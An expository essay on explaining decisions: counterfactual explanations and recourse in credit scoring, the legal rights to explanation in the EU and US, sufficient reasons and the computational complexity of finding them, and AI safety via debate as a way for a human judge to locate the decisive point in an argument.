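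The study of AI risk is consistent with this worry. The two sides understood each other's arguments but hardly moved, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that "difficult-to-articulate worldviews" may be part of the reason. But this doesn't show that the worry is right, since the disagreement may have persisted only because the facts in dispute lie too far in the future. The fourth step of double crux is a partial safeguard. If the engineer imagines that the cracks are harmless and finds she is still worried, she knows to keep looking. But this relies on her noticing what her belief responds to, and the objection is that people are bad at noticing this.

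A better test is to ask her for forecasts instead of reasons. She can estimate the chance of failure if the river were a metre lower, or look at photographs of twenty other embankments and say which worry her. Her answers would show what her judgement responds to, much as sensitivity analysis does for a model whose workings nobody has examined. The conditional forecasts in FRI's studies do this crudely. Comparing rollouts avoids asking a model to introspect, but still relies on its written reasoning, which may not have produced its answer.

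If the adviser can't find a crux, the adviser should tell the city that the engineer's warning is an intuition and describe the experience behind it. For example, the adviser could report that she has inspected 200 embankments, expected nine to fail, and was right about seven. The city can use that record to decide how far to trust her, even though neither she nor the adviser can explain what is wrong with this embankment.

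## Counterfactual explanations and recourse for people judged by a model

A lender can probe a computer model much more thoroughly than the city could probe its engineer's judgement. The city could only show her more photographs and ask again, whereas the lender can change one fact about an application and rerun the model as often as it likes. The lender can therefore explain a refusal even if nobody understands how the model works. But the city wanted to know what its own decision depended on, while a loan applicant is told about a decision that somebody else has already used a model to make about her.

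### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a lender scores its applicants with this formula, where income is in tens of thousands of dollars:

score = 2 × income + 3 × years in job − 4 × missed payments

A lender gives a loan to anyone with at least 10 points. One applicant earns $40,000, has been in her job for a year and has missed one payment. She scores 8 + 3 − 4 = 7, so the lender refuses her.

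The lender could give her any of three counterfactual explanations, each based on a small change that would have got her the loan:

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Income of $55,000 instead of $40,000 | 11 + 3 − 4 = 10 |
| Two years in the job instead of one | 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 8 + 3 − 0 = 11 |

All three explanations are true. So are many combinations, such as an income of $47,500 with a year and a half in the job. Each of the three inputs is a crux of the lender's decision, but the lender may mention only one, and which one it mentions will affect what the applicant does next. If she hears about her income, she may ask for a raise. If she hears about her time in the job, she may wait a year. If she hears about the missed payment, she can't go back and pay on time, but she may check the record. If the record is wrong, she can contest the refusal at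 once, which she wouldn't have thought to do if the lender had mentioned only her income.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations tell people what would have changed a decision, to help them understand it, contest it, or get a better one in future. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused him a loan because he earned £30,000, and that it would have offered him one if he had earned £45,000. It can say this without revealing its model.

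To find such an explanation, a computer looks for the nearest case that the model would have scored high enough:

arg min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ* · (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *x*′ is the altered data, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered data, and *y*′ is the score she needs. The first term penalises missing that score. The second penalises large changes, measured by the distance *d*(*x*, *x*′). The weight *λ* controls how much a miss matters. In practice, the computer finds the best *x*′ for a small *λ*, then raises *λ* and repeats the search until the score is close enough to the target.

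Measuring the distance requires a way to compare $15,000 with a year. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value, and then add up the results. Suppose this deviation is $15,000 for income, 2.5 years for time in the job, and 1 for missed payments. (If most applicants had never missed a payment, the last figure would be zero, and the lender would need another scale.) The raise then has a distance of 1, the extra year 0.4, and one fewer missed payment 1, so the search picks the extra year. It stops at a score of 9.33 with *λ* at 0.1, 9.93 with *λ* at 1, and 9.993 with *λ* at 10, which the lender can round up to 10.

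Which change counts as smallest depends on who else applied. If a second lender used the same scoring formula, but the deviation among its applicants was $30,000 for income and one year for time in the job, the distances would be 0.5 for the raise and 1 for each of the other changes. This lender would tell the same woman that she needed a higher income.

Adding up the changes also tends to produce short explanations. If the search instead minimised straight-line distance without rescaling the inputs, the nearest passing case would be one nobody could use, with an income of about $42,100, 1.31 years in the job and 0.59 of a missed payment. The smallest change is easy to find by hand for this formula, but the search can be very hard for complex models, as the next section explains.

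When Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicted law students' grades, some of the explanations changed the student's race to white. A student can't act on that, but it would give her strong grounds to contest the prediction. The best explanation for contesting a decision can be useless for getting a better decision, so a lender needs to know which an applicant wants to do.

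### From an explanation to something a person can do

Recourse is a change a person can actually make to obtain a better decision from a model. The missed payment offers none, because it is in the past. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) built this restriction into the search:

minimise cost(*a*; *x*) subject to *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval and *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

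Here *a* is the change to the applicant's data, and *A*(*x*) is the set of changes she can make. Some inputs cannot change, and others, such as years of education, can change in only one direction. For models that add up weighted inputs, like the loan formula, the method either finds the easiest permitted change that would reverse the decision or proves that there isn't one. A lender can therefore find out, before using a model, how many applicants would have no way to change its decision.

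That proof depends on which changes the lender counts as possible. A pensioner with an income of $30,000, no job and no missed payments scores 6. If the lender assumes she won't go back to work and her pension is fixed, she has no recourse. If it assumes she could take a job, she does.

Even a possible change can have side effects. Suppose the original applicant raises her income to $55,000 by moving to a better-paid job. Her time in the job falls to zero, so her new score is 11 + 0 − 4 = 7, the same as before. In a new job she would need $70,000 to pass. The lender's statement about her income was true only if everything else stayed the same.

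Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that lenders should recommend actions instead of describing the nearest passing cases, and use a causal model to predict what else each action would change. In their example, a person's salary plus five times his bank balance must reach $225,000. He has a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, so the nearest passing cases have a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in his position save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 would also add $3,000 to his balance, so he would pass with a raise of $10,000 rather than the $25,000 given by the usual method.

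This works only if the causal model is right about him. If he saves 10% of the raise, his balance grows by $1,000, the total comes to $215,000 and the lender refuses him again. A lender has plenty of data about its applicants' finances but knows much less about what each would do after a raise.

One way to cope with this ignorance is to offer several options and let the applicant choose. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) search for a set of passing cases that are close to the applicant's own but different from each other. For two options at a distance *d* from each other, their measure of diversity is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is 0 for identical options and approaches 1 as *d* grows. On the first lender's scale, incomes of $55,000 and $58,000 are 0.2 apart, so that pair has a diversity of only 0.31. The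 options of an income of $55,000 and a second year in the job are 1.4 apart, so their diversity is 0.83.

The longer explanation is better here because the applicant has her own decision to make. She might ask for a raise, wait, or go to another lender, and only she knows how hard each would be for her. A lender that cuts the explanation down to one change is guessing which option would suit her best.

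### Reasons that are no use to the applicant

Many lenders list the inputs that counted most in the decision rather than suggest changes, as *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes. They often pick these inputs with SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. For a formula as simple as the loan score, SHAP gives the number of points the applicant gained or lost on each input compared with the average applicant.

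Suppose the average applicant earns $45,000, has been in the job for two years and has missed 0.1 payments. The refused applicant then compares as follows:

| Input | Points lost against the average | Values she could reach in two years | Share of those values that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3.6 | None below 1 | 0 |
| Years in job | 3 | 2 or 3 | 100% |
| Income | 1 | $45,000, $50,000, $55,000 or $60,000 | 50% |

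A notice that gave only one reason would list the missed payment, the only input she cannot improve. Cheon and colleagues instead propose ranking inputs by a responsiveness score, the probability that a person can get the outcome she wants by changing that input. If all the values in the table are equally likely, the last column gives these scores, and her time in the job ranks first.

A study of lending found that standard practice can present people with "reasons without recourse". The study's method also identifies people whose prediction is fixed, so that a lender does not send them reasons that look like advice. But a missed payment may still belong in the notice, since it is the item the applicant would most want to check for a mistake.

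Scoring the inputs separately can also hide a way to pass, just as testing findings separately hid the case for the flood barrier. For example, a man who earns $30,000, has just started a job and has never missed a payment scores 6. Over the next year, a $10,000 raise by itself would bring his score to 8, and staying in the job by itself would bring it to 9. He would pass only with both, which would bring it to 11.

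### Hidden assumptions and hidden shortcuts

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) examines what must be true for such explanations to help. A change in an input must correspond to something a person can do, which the example of moving to a new job has already put in doubt. It must be possible to tell from the data alone how hard one change is compared with another, but waiting a year may be much harder for one person than for another with the same record. The inputs must also matter only to this decision, but if the applicant works nights to raise her income, she may pass the lender's test and lose her childcare.

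They also point out that the explanations treat the outcome as a simple yes or no. At 10 points the applicant might get the loan at an interest rate she can't afford. And in a more complicated model, a higher income could count in her favour up to some level and against her after that, so an applicant who raised her income by more than the advice called for might be refused.

A lender could avoid some of these problems by learning more about the applicant's life, but the applicant may not want it to know more. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because an explanation meant to give people more control may require them to hand over more information and let the lender judge what is good for them.

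All this assumes an honest lender, but *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest one could secretly favour some applicants. Many search programs start from the applicant's data and make small improvements until no small step helps, so they can stop at a passing case that is not the nearest one. Slack and colleagues trained models so that the search ended at a distant passing case when it started from people's real data, but at a close one when it started from slightly altered data. A lender that knew the alteration could use it only for people it favoured and give them advice that was much easier to follow. An auditor who ran the search on the real data would see changes of a similar size for every group.

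In experiments on loans and violent crime, the alteration made the changes needed for recourse up to 20 times smaller for some groups. The trick would not work on the loan formula, which has no false stopping points where a search could get stuck. On other models, an auditor could make the trick harder by starting each search from many places. The study shows that such a model is possible, but it does not show that any lender uses one.

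### Advice that expires

The applicant who follows the explanation's advice to stay in her job comes back a year later with 10 points. If the lender has raised its pass mark to 11 by then, it will refuse her again. Lenders update their models for ordinary reasons, such as changes in who applies or better training methods.

Researchers have mostly responded with robust recourse, which means recommending a larger change so that the person will still pass if the model shifts a little. If the pass mark might rise to 11, the applicant would need an income of $60,000 instead of $55,000. If the weight on income might also fall from 2 to 1.8, she would need about $66,700. She would then need a raise of about $26,700 instead of $15,000, to protect her against updates that the lender may never make.

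*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that developers should carry more of this burden, and supports its claims with a study of 36 datasets. Often, several updated models would predict about equally well. The developer can choose the one that keeps earlier advice valid. Suppose a lender has two candidates, each with a pass mark of 10:

| Updated formula | Applicant who stayed two years in the job | Applicant who raised her income to $55,000 |
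|---|---|---|
| 2 × income + 2 × years − 3 × missed payments | 9 | 10 |
| 1.5 × income + 4 × years − 4 × missed payments | 10 | 8.25 |

If the lender advised everyone to stay in their jobs, it should choose the second formula. If it gave different people different advice, it will break a promise to someone whichever formula it chooses. Offering several options made the explanation more useful, but it also gives the lender more promises to keep.

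The advice can also cause the model update that makes it stop working. Suppose 90% of applicants with two years in their job used to repay, and the lender requires at least 85%. The lender then starts telling people to stay in their job for two years, and those who stay only to get the loan repay 70% of the time. If they make up a quarter of the people with two years in the job, the group's repayment rate falls to 85%. If they make up half, it falls to 80%, and the lender will refuse the whole group once it retrains the model. This can happen if staying in a job indicates reliability without causing it.

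*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a standard for avoiding this, which requires the retrained model to accept anyone the original model would accept after following the advice, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed it. The advice to stay in the job fails that standard because it works only while few people follow it.

A lender could also promise in writing to honour its explanation for a year. It would then bear the cost of any resulting bad loans, so it would have a reason to give advice that makes people more likely to repay.

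### What the law requires

In the European Union, the most important ruling so far began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. The Court of Justice of the European Union calls her CK in its judgment. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that suggested very good credit standing and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

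The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In 2019 an Austrian court found that CK had not received it. Another court then had to work out what the company should hand over, and appointed an expert. The expert said the company should provide CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the company had told her the truth.

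The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

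This comes close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed more than seven years earlier, but the word "could" means that counterfactual explanations are optional. A single counterfactual probably would not be enough. If the lender in the example said only that a second year in the job would have been sufficient, the applicant would not learn that it had also used her income and her missed payment. A counterfactual alone also would not have told CK why a good score had led to a refusal.

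Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, as the basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not mention counterfactuals, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. It may matter most when an employee makes the final decision with a system's help, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply.

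It is unclear when this right takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left the general starting date at 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also notes, and postponed three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so read literally, it has applied since August. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

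Some applicants may wait even longer. Under the amended Act, systems on the market before the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that never significantly changes an old model's design might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still apply.

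In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses someone to send an adverse-action notice with its reasons. According to *Circular 2023-03* (2023) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, the reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the official commentary on Regulation B does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. The woman with 7 points would not learn from this that one more year would have got her the loan.

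The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The 2023 circular added that they could not just tick the nearest item on the government's sample form if it was not the real reason. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Krieg DeVault says the bureau's reasons for a large batch of such withdrawals included that it was cutting back enforcement and that non-binding guidance creates no rights. The withdrawal removed the federal guidance on this point but did not change the Act or Regulation B, so a lender that cannot name the principal reasons for its model's refusals is probably still breaking the law.

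## The smallest set of facts that settles an answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have got a refused applicant the loan. She might instead want a sufficient reason, the facts that were enough to refuse her whatever else her application contained. Both are fair readings of "what the decision depended on", but they can differ greatly.

### A decision without a crux

Suppose a city treats its upstream embankment as sound if most of seven tests are positive. If four are positive, each of those four is a crux, because changing any one of them to negative would reverse the conclusion. If five are positive, there is no crux, because at least four stay positive whichever single result changes. The conclusion still depends on the tests, however. Any four of the five positives are a sufficient reason, because they settle the conclusion whatever the other three tests show.

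| Positive tests | Cruxes | Smallest sufficient reasons | Reversals needed to change the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 1 (all four positives) | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 0 | 5 (any four positives) | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | 35 (any four positives) | 4 |

So a well-supported conclusion may have no cruxes. An adviser who reported only cruxes would leave out the tests when all seven were positive, and the city might think nobody had tested the embankment. It would be better to report that the conclusion would change only if at least four of the seven results were wrong. The person with eight reasons for a belief, any five of which were enough, also had no cruxes.

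### Certificate size

Mathematicians have a measure for how many facts it takes to settle an answer. It applies to Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all yes or no. A certificate is a set of inputs whose values force the output, and *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) gives the size of the smallest one for an input *a* as

*C*(*f*, *a*) = min |*S*| such that *f*(*a*′) = *f*(*a*) for every *a*′ that agrees with *a* on *S*

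The size depends heavily on the rule that turns the facts into an answer:

| Rule | Answer | Certificate size with 7 facts | With 101 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject if any check fails | Reject | 1 | 1 |
| Reject if any check fails | Approve | 7 | 101 |
| Go with the majority | Either | 4 | 51 |
| Yes if the number of yeses is odd (parity) | Either | 7 | 101 |

Under the first rule, one failed check settles a rejection, but settling an approval takes every check, because any unexamined one might have failed. Settling a majority takes just over half the facts. Parity works like a lamp with several switches, each of which flips it between on and off. Someone who knows the positions of six out of seven switches can't tell whether the lamp is lit. Every switch is also a crux, so on either reading the explanation must include all seven.

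The kind of question therefore limits how short a complete explanation can be, however skilful the explainer. One photograph of a hole proves that an embankment has a weak spot, but proving that it has none requires inspecting its whole length. Similarly, a single sign error was enough to spoil an argument in one of the manuscripts OpenAI withdrew, but confirming a proof requires checking every step.

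Certificate size measures how much a sceptic has to check, not how many words the explanation needs. "61 of the 101 tests were positive" is a short and complete explanation for a reader who trusts the count, but a reader who doesn't would have to look at 51 positive results to be sure of the conclusion.

### Sufficient reasons for a model's decision

Researchers in formal explainable AI, who want explanations with mathematical guarantees, apply this idea to trained models. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) defined an explanation as a part of the input that fixes the model's decision, but would no longer fix it if anything were dropped. Darwiche and Hirth called this a sufficient reason in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Other researchers, including Joao Marques-Silva, call it an abductive explanation.

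In one of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, a college admits applicants who passed its entrance exam and have high grades, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are not high. His admission has two sufficient reasons: the exam with his earlier application, and the exam with his work experience.

The exam appears in both, and it is the only fact whose reversal alone would have kept Greg out. Darwiche and Hirth prove that reversing any one fact that appears in every sufficient reason changes the decision. The converse also holds, because a sufficient reason that omits a fact still guarantees the decision after that fact changes. For yes-or-no facts, the cruxes are therefore exactly the facts that appear in every sufficient reason. Greg's decision has one crux, and the five positive tests have none because each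 test is missing from one of the sufficient reasons.

When a decision has several sufficient reasons, whoever explains it can hide something by choosing which one to give. A second college in the same paper accepts a rich hometown instead of high grades. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich town. The college could truthfully explain her admission by her exam and her grades, without revealing that it favours rich towns. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes an applicant, Robin, whose admission has five sufficient reasons. Only three of the five include a protected feature, meaning a feature that shouldn't affect the decision. For another applicant, Scott, all four sufficient reasons include a protected feature, so the college could not avoid mentioning one.

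Giving every sufficient reason would prevent this, but there can be far too many. If 61 of 101 tests are positive, there are about 90 billion ways to choose 51 of those 61.

### How "why?" relates to "why not?"

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves that sufficient reasons and reversals are closely connected. It defines a contrastive explanation as a set of facts that could change the answer if they all changed together, and from which nothing can be dropped. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but it identifies only which inputs to change, not their new values.

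Greg has two contrastive explanations. One is the exam. The other is his earlier application together with his work experience, because losing only one of them would not have led to rejection. Each explanation contains at least one fact from each of his sufficient reasons, because a change that left a whole sufficient reason untouched could not alter the answer.

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set without one. Ignatiev and colleagues show that the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A complete list of either kind is therefore enough to work out the other.

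For the loan applicant with 7 points, changing just one of her income, her time in the job or her missed payment could have reversed the refusal. A hitting set must include all three, so the only sufficient reason for refusing her is her entire application. A counterfactual is shorter because it needs to mention only one input. In other cases, the sufficient reason is shorter. If an application has failed six checks, any one of them is enough to explain the rejection, but the applicant has to fix all six to be accepted.

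According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a fact belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. An adviser can safely leave out any fact that belongs to neither.

The connection also makes explanations easier to compute. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can quickly find all the contrastive explanations of a decision tree's answer, even when there are too many sufficient reasons to list. For neural networks, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that it is often faster to find the contrastive explanations and derive the smallest sufficient reason from them than to search for that reason directly.

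### How hard the search is

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues worked out how hard it is to find these explanations for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. Decision trees are series of questions about the inputs. Perceptrons add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, as the loan formula does. The neural networks in the study have several layers of such sums, with a simple operation called ReLU between layers.

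| Task | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the answer | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Check whether given facts are sufficient | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is "easy" if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. No known method is this fast in every case for an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. To find the smallest sufficient reason for a network's answer, a program must search through sets of facts and, for each set, check whether any combination of the other facts could change the answer.

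For a perceptron, the smallest set can be found by ranking the facts by how strongly they favour the answer, then taking them from the top until the rest cannot overturn it. For a decision tree, the smallest set can be hard to find, which is more surprising because people usually regard trees as easy to understand. The facts tested on the path to the answer are easy to read off and are sufficient, but a much smaller set may also be sufficient.

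Accepting a high probability instead of certainty does not make the general problem easy. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that neural networks can imitate. The task is to find a small set of facts that fixes the answer with at least a chosen probability when the other facts are random. This problem is complete for NP^PP, another class whose hardest problems have no known algorithm that is fast in the worst case.

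Even finding a set close to the smallest is hard. Unless every NP problem can be solved quickly, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−*α*) of the smallest, where *d* is the number of inputs and *α* is any positive number. With 1,000 inputs and *α* at 0.1, that factor is about 500, while listing every input is already within a factor of 1,000.

These results describe the worst case. A particular bank's model may be much easier to explain, and the only way to find out is to try.

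### What current tools achieve

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to search for an explanation of an image classifier's answer. The program starts with every pixel in the explanation. It removes one, and a verifier checks whether any permitted change to the pixels outside the explanation could alter the answer. If so, the program puts the pixel back. It then moves on to the next pixel.

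This takes one check per pixel, and each check may be very slow. A similar search took hours for the small networks in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) with one type of logic solver. Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. They design the smaller network so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. They then enlarge it in stages, which lets the explanation shrink.

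The search guarantees only that no single pixel can be dropped, and a different order of removal might have led to a smaller set. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give a small example in which either the first input alone or the second and third together are sufficient. A program that discarded the first input would stop with the other two.

Their own method, FAME, removes many pixels at once. It cannot do this by testing each separately, because pixels that are irrelevant individually may be decisive together, as the two flood findings were. FAME instead calculates a limit on the combined effect of a whole batch. Boumazouza and colleagues compared an established tool, VeriX+, with a combination of FAME and VeriX+ on handwritten digits and traffic signs. The table gives average sizes and times for one explanation on a computer with an Apple M2 Pro processor:

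| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME with VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 seconds | 224 pixels, 14 seconds |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 seconds | 114 pixels, 34 seconds |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 seconds | 333 pixels, 9 seconds |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 seconds | 322 pixels, 138 seconds |

FAME gave a larger explanation in one of the four cases, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that it consistently gives smaller ones. Even the better explanations include between 14% and 29% of the 784 pixels in each digit image. The guarantee also covers only small changes to the pixels outside the explanation, up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs on what is normally a scale from 0 to 1. If those pixels could take any value, the explanations would have to be at least as large, and probably much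 larger.

A person can take in 114 highlighted pixels at a glance because they form a picture, but a minister could not take in 114 findings that way. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) acknowledges the general criticism that sufficient reasons can become too large to comprehend. It partly addresses this by ignoring combinations of facts that cannot occur, since an explanation doesn't need to hold for them.

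### Settling for high probability

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that critics often call the demand for certainty too strict. The usual alternative is a set of facts that keeps the answer the same with, say, 95% probability when the other facts vary at random. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) presents this as a concession to the limits of human cognition.

Accepting a high probability instead of certainty can make a reason much smaller. Suppose most of 101 tests are positive, and an unexamined test is equally likely to be positive or negative. Being certain that most are positive takes 51 positive results, but 16 are enough for a probability of about 96%. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that there is no limit to how much smaller a probabilistic reason can be than the smallest certain one. The lamp's reason can't be shortened this way,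 because if even one switch is unknown and equally likely to be up or down, the chance of being right is 50%.

Which facts are enough to explain a decision depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. Suppose an application must pass seven checks, and each check independently has a 99% chance of passing. Any two passed checks then "explain" an approval with 95% probability, because the other five will probably all pass. But the college or bank runs the checks to catch rare failures, and this explanation leaves out most of the evidence that there were none.

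Popular tools for finding such explanations don't always find the smallest set of facts, or even a sufficient one. One of them, Anchors, tests candidate sets on samples of possible inputs, and its search doesn't guarantee a result close to the shortest. Bassan and colleagues found that most sets from methods of this kind were not strictly sufficient.

### When even the whole input is not enough

When all inputs have the same fixed list of entries, every decision has a sufficient reason, because in the worst case the whole input is one. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail for texts, molecules and other inputs that vary in size. For example, the one-word review "great" is positive, but the word also appears in "not great", which is negative. So even the whole review doesn't guarantee a positive answer in every text that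 contains it.

They looked for such conflicts in ten datasets of molecules, proteins, peptides and reviews, and found them in nine. In one dataset, 14% of the molecules were contained in another molecule with a different label. In a dataset of enzymes the figure was 2.2%, but removing every conflict would have required relabelling 82% of the enzymes. Any model that fits the labels in those nine datasets will give some answers that have no sufficient reason of this kind.

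A few words from a text may seem to settle an answer until other words in the text change it. An explanation can avoid this problem by including "and there are no other words", but that is a claim about the entire text. A city that keeps receiving new findings has a similar problem. A report that the embankment is sound may seem to settle the question, until another finding shows that the crew tested the wrong embankment.

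## Debate between AI systems as a way to find the decisive point

A city has some reason to trust an embankment without inspecting its whole length if someone who badly wants to find a hole in it has looked and failed. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving AI systems a similar motive to find flaws by making them argue against each other.

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two systems see the same question and each states an answer. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the system that gave the most useful true information. One side wins only if the other loses, so developers can train both by having them play repeatedly. Irving and colleagues hoped that the honest system would win because lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they presented this as a claim to test.

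In an example from "AI safety via debate", two debaters, Alice and Bob, advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss the beaches or the weather. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would have given up on Alaska. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's claims, however many the opponent has made.

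### One path through the tree

Suppose Alice says the embankment is sound and gives three supporting claims. Each of these rests on three more, and so on for four levels, which makes 81 facts at the bottom. Bob picks the claim he thinks is weakest, Alice gives her three reasons for it, and Bob picks again. After four picks they reach a single fact, such as the reading on one water gauge, and the judge checks it.

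| Supporting claims for each claim | Levels | Facts at the bottom | Steps the judge follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,561 | 8 |

Extra branches make the case much larger but leave the judge's path the same length. Only extra levels make the path longer.

Debate can also settle questions that have no small certificate, such as whether a lamp is lit when flipping any one of 101 switches turns it on or off. Alice says whether each half of the switches has an odd or even number in the "up" position, and Bob says which half she has wrong. They repeat this with the half Bob picked, and after at most seven halvings they reach one switch, which the judge checks. If Alice lied about the lamp, she must also lie about at least one half at every stage, so Bob can keep picking a half she lied about until only one switch is left.

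### What the judge learns

A debate gives the judge a verdict and one tested point, but it doesn't explain the whole case. If Alice's claim was false and Bob played well, the tested point is a real flaw. If her claim was true, any point Bob picked would have held up, so the gauge reading explains little about why the embankment is sound. The judge trusts the other 80 facts only because a capable opponent could have attacked them and didn't. That is a poor reason to trust them if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model and share a blind spot.

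The point the judge checks can also be trivial. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate about a large software change. The debaters trace an alleged fault to a library of existing code, and the judge only has to check which version of the library is in use. That check may be enough to reject the change, but someone deciding whether to repair the change or start again would need to know how many other faults it has.

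The city should therefore choose its question carefully. A debate about whether to build the barrier is more likely to end on a crux than one about whether the embankment is sound, because each side needs arguments that would tip the choice. The embankment debate might end on a fact that doesn't affect that choice. But even the barrier debate would give the city only one crux, while comparing many rollouts can produce dozens.

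### What debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a computer program that can solve only "easy" problems by itself. The program can also settle NP problems if an AI system shows it an answer to check.

A judge who hears one statement from each side can settle problems in Σ₂ᵖ, such as whether a neural network's answer has a sufficient reason of a given size. Alice names a set of facts, Bob looks for a change to the other facts that would reverse the answer, and the judge runs the network once to check whether Bob's change does so. If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes.

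The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The evidence must also be genuine, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. Irving and colleagues call the theorem's result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a calculation with about a million yes-or-no steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the disputed step and three for its result and two inputs. Doubling the number of steps adds only one bit. This result also assumes all-powerful debaters.

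### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

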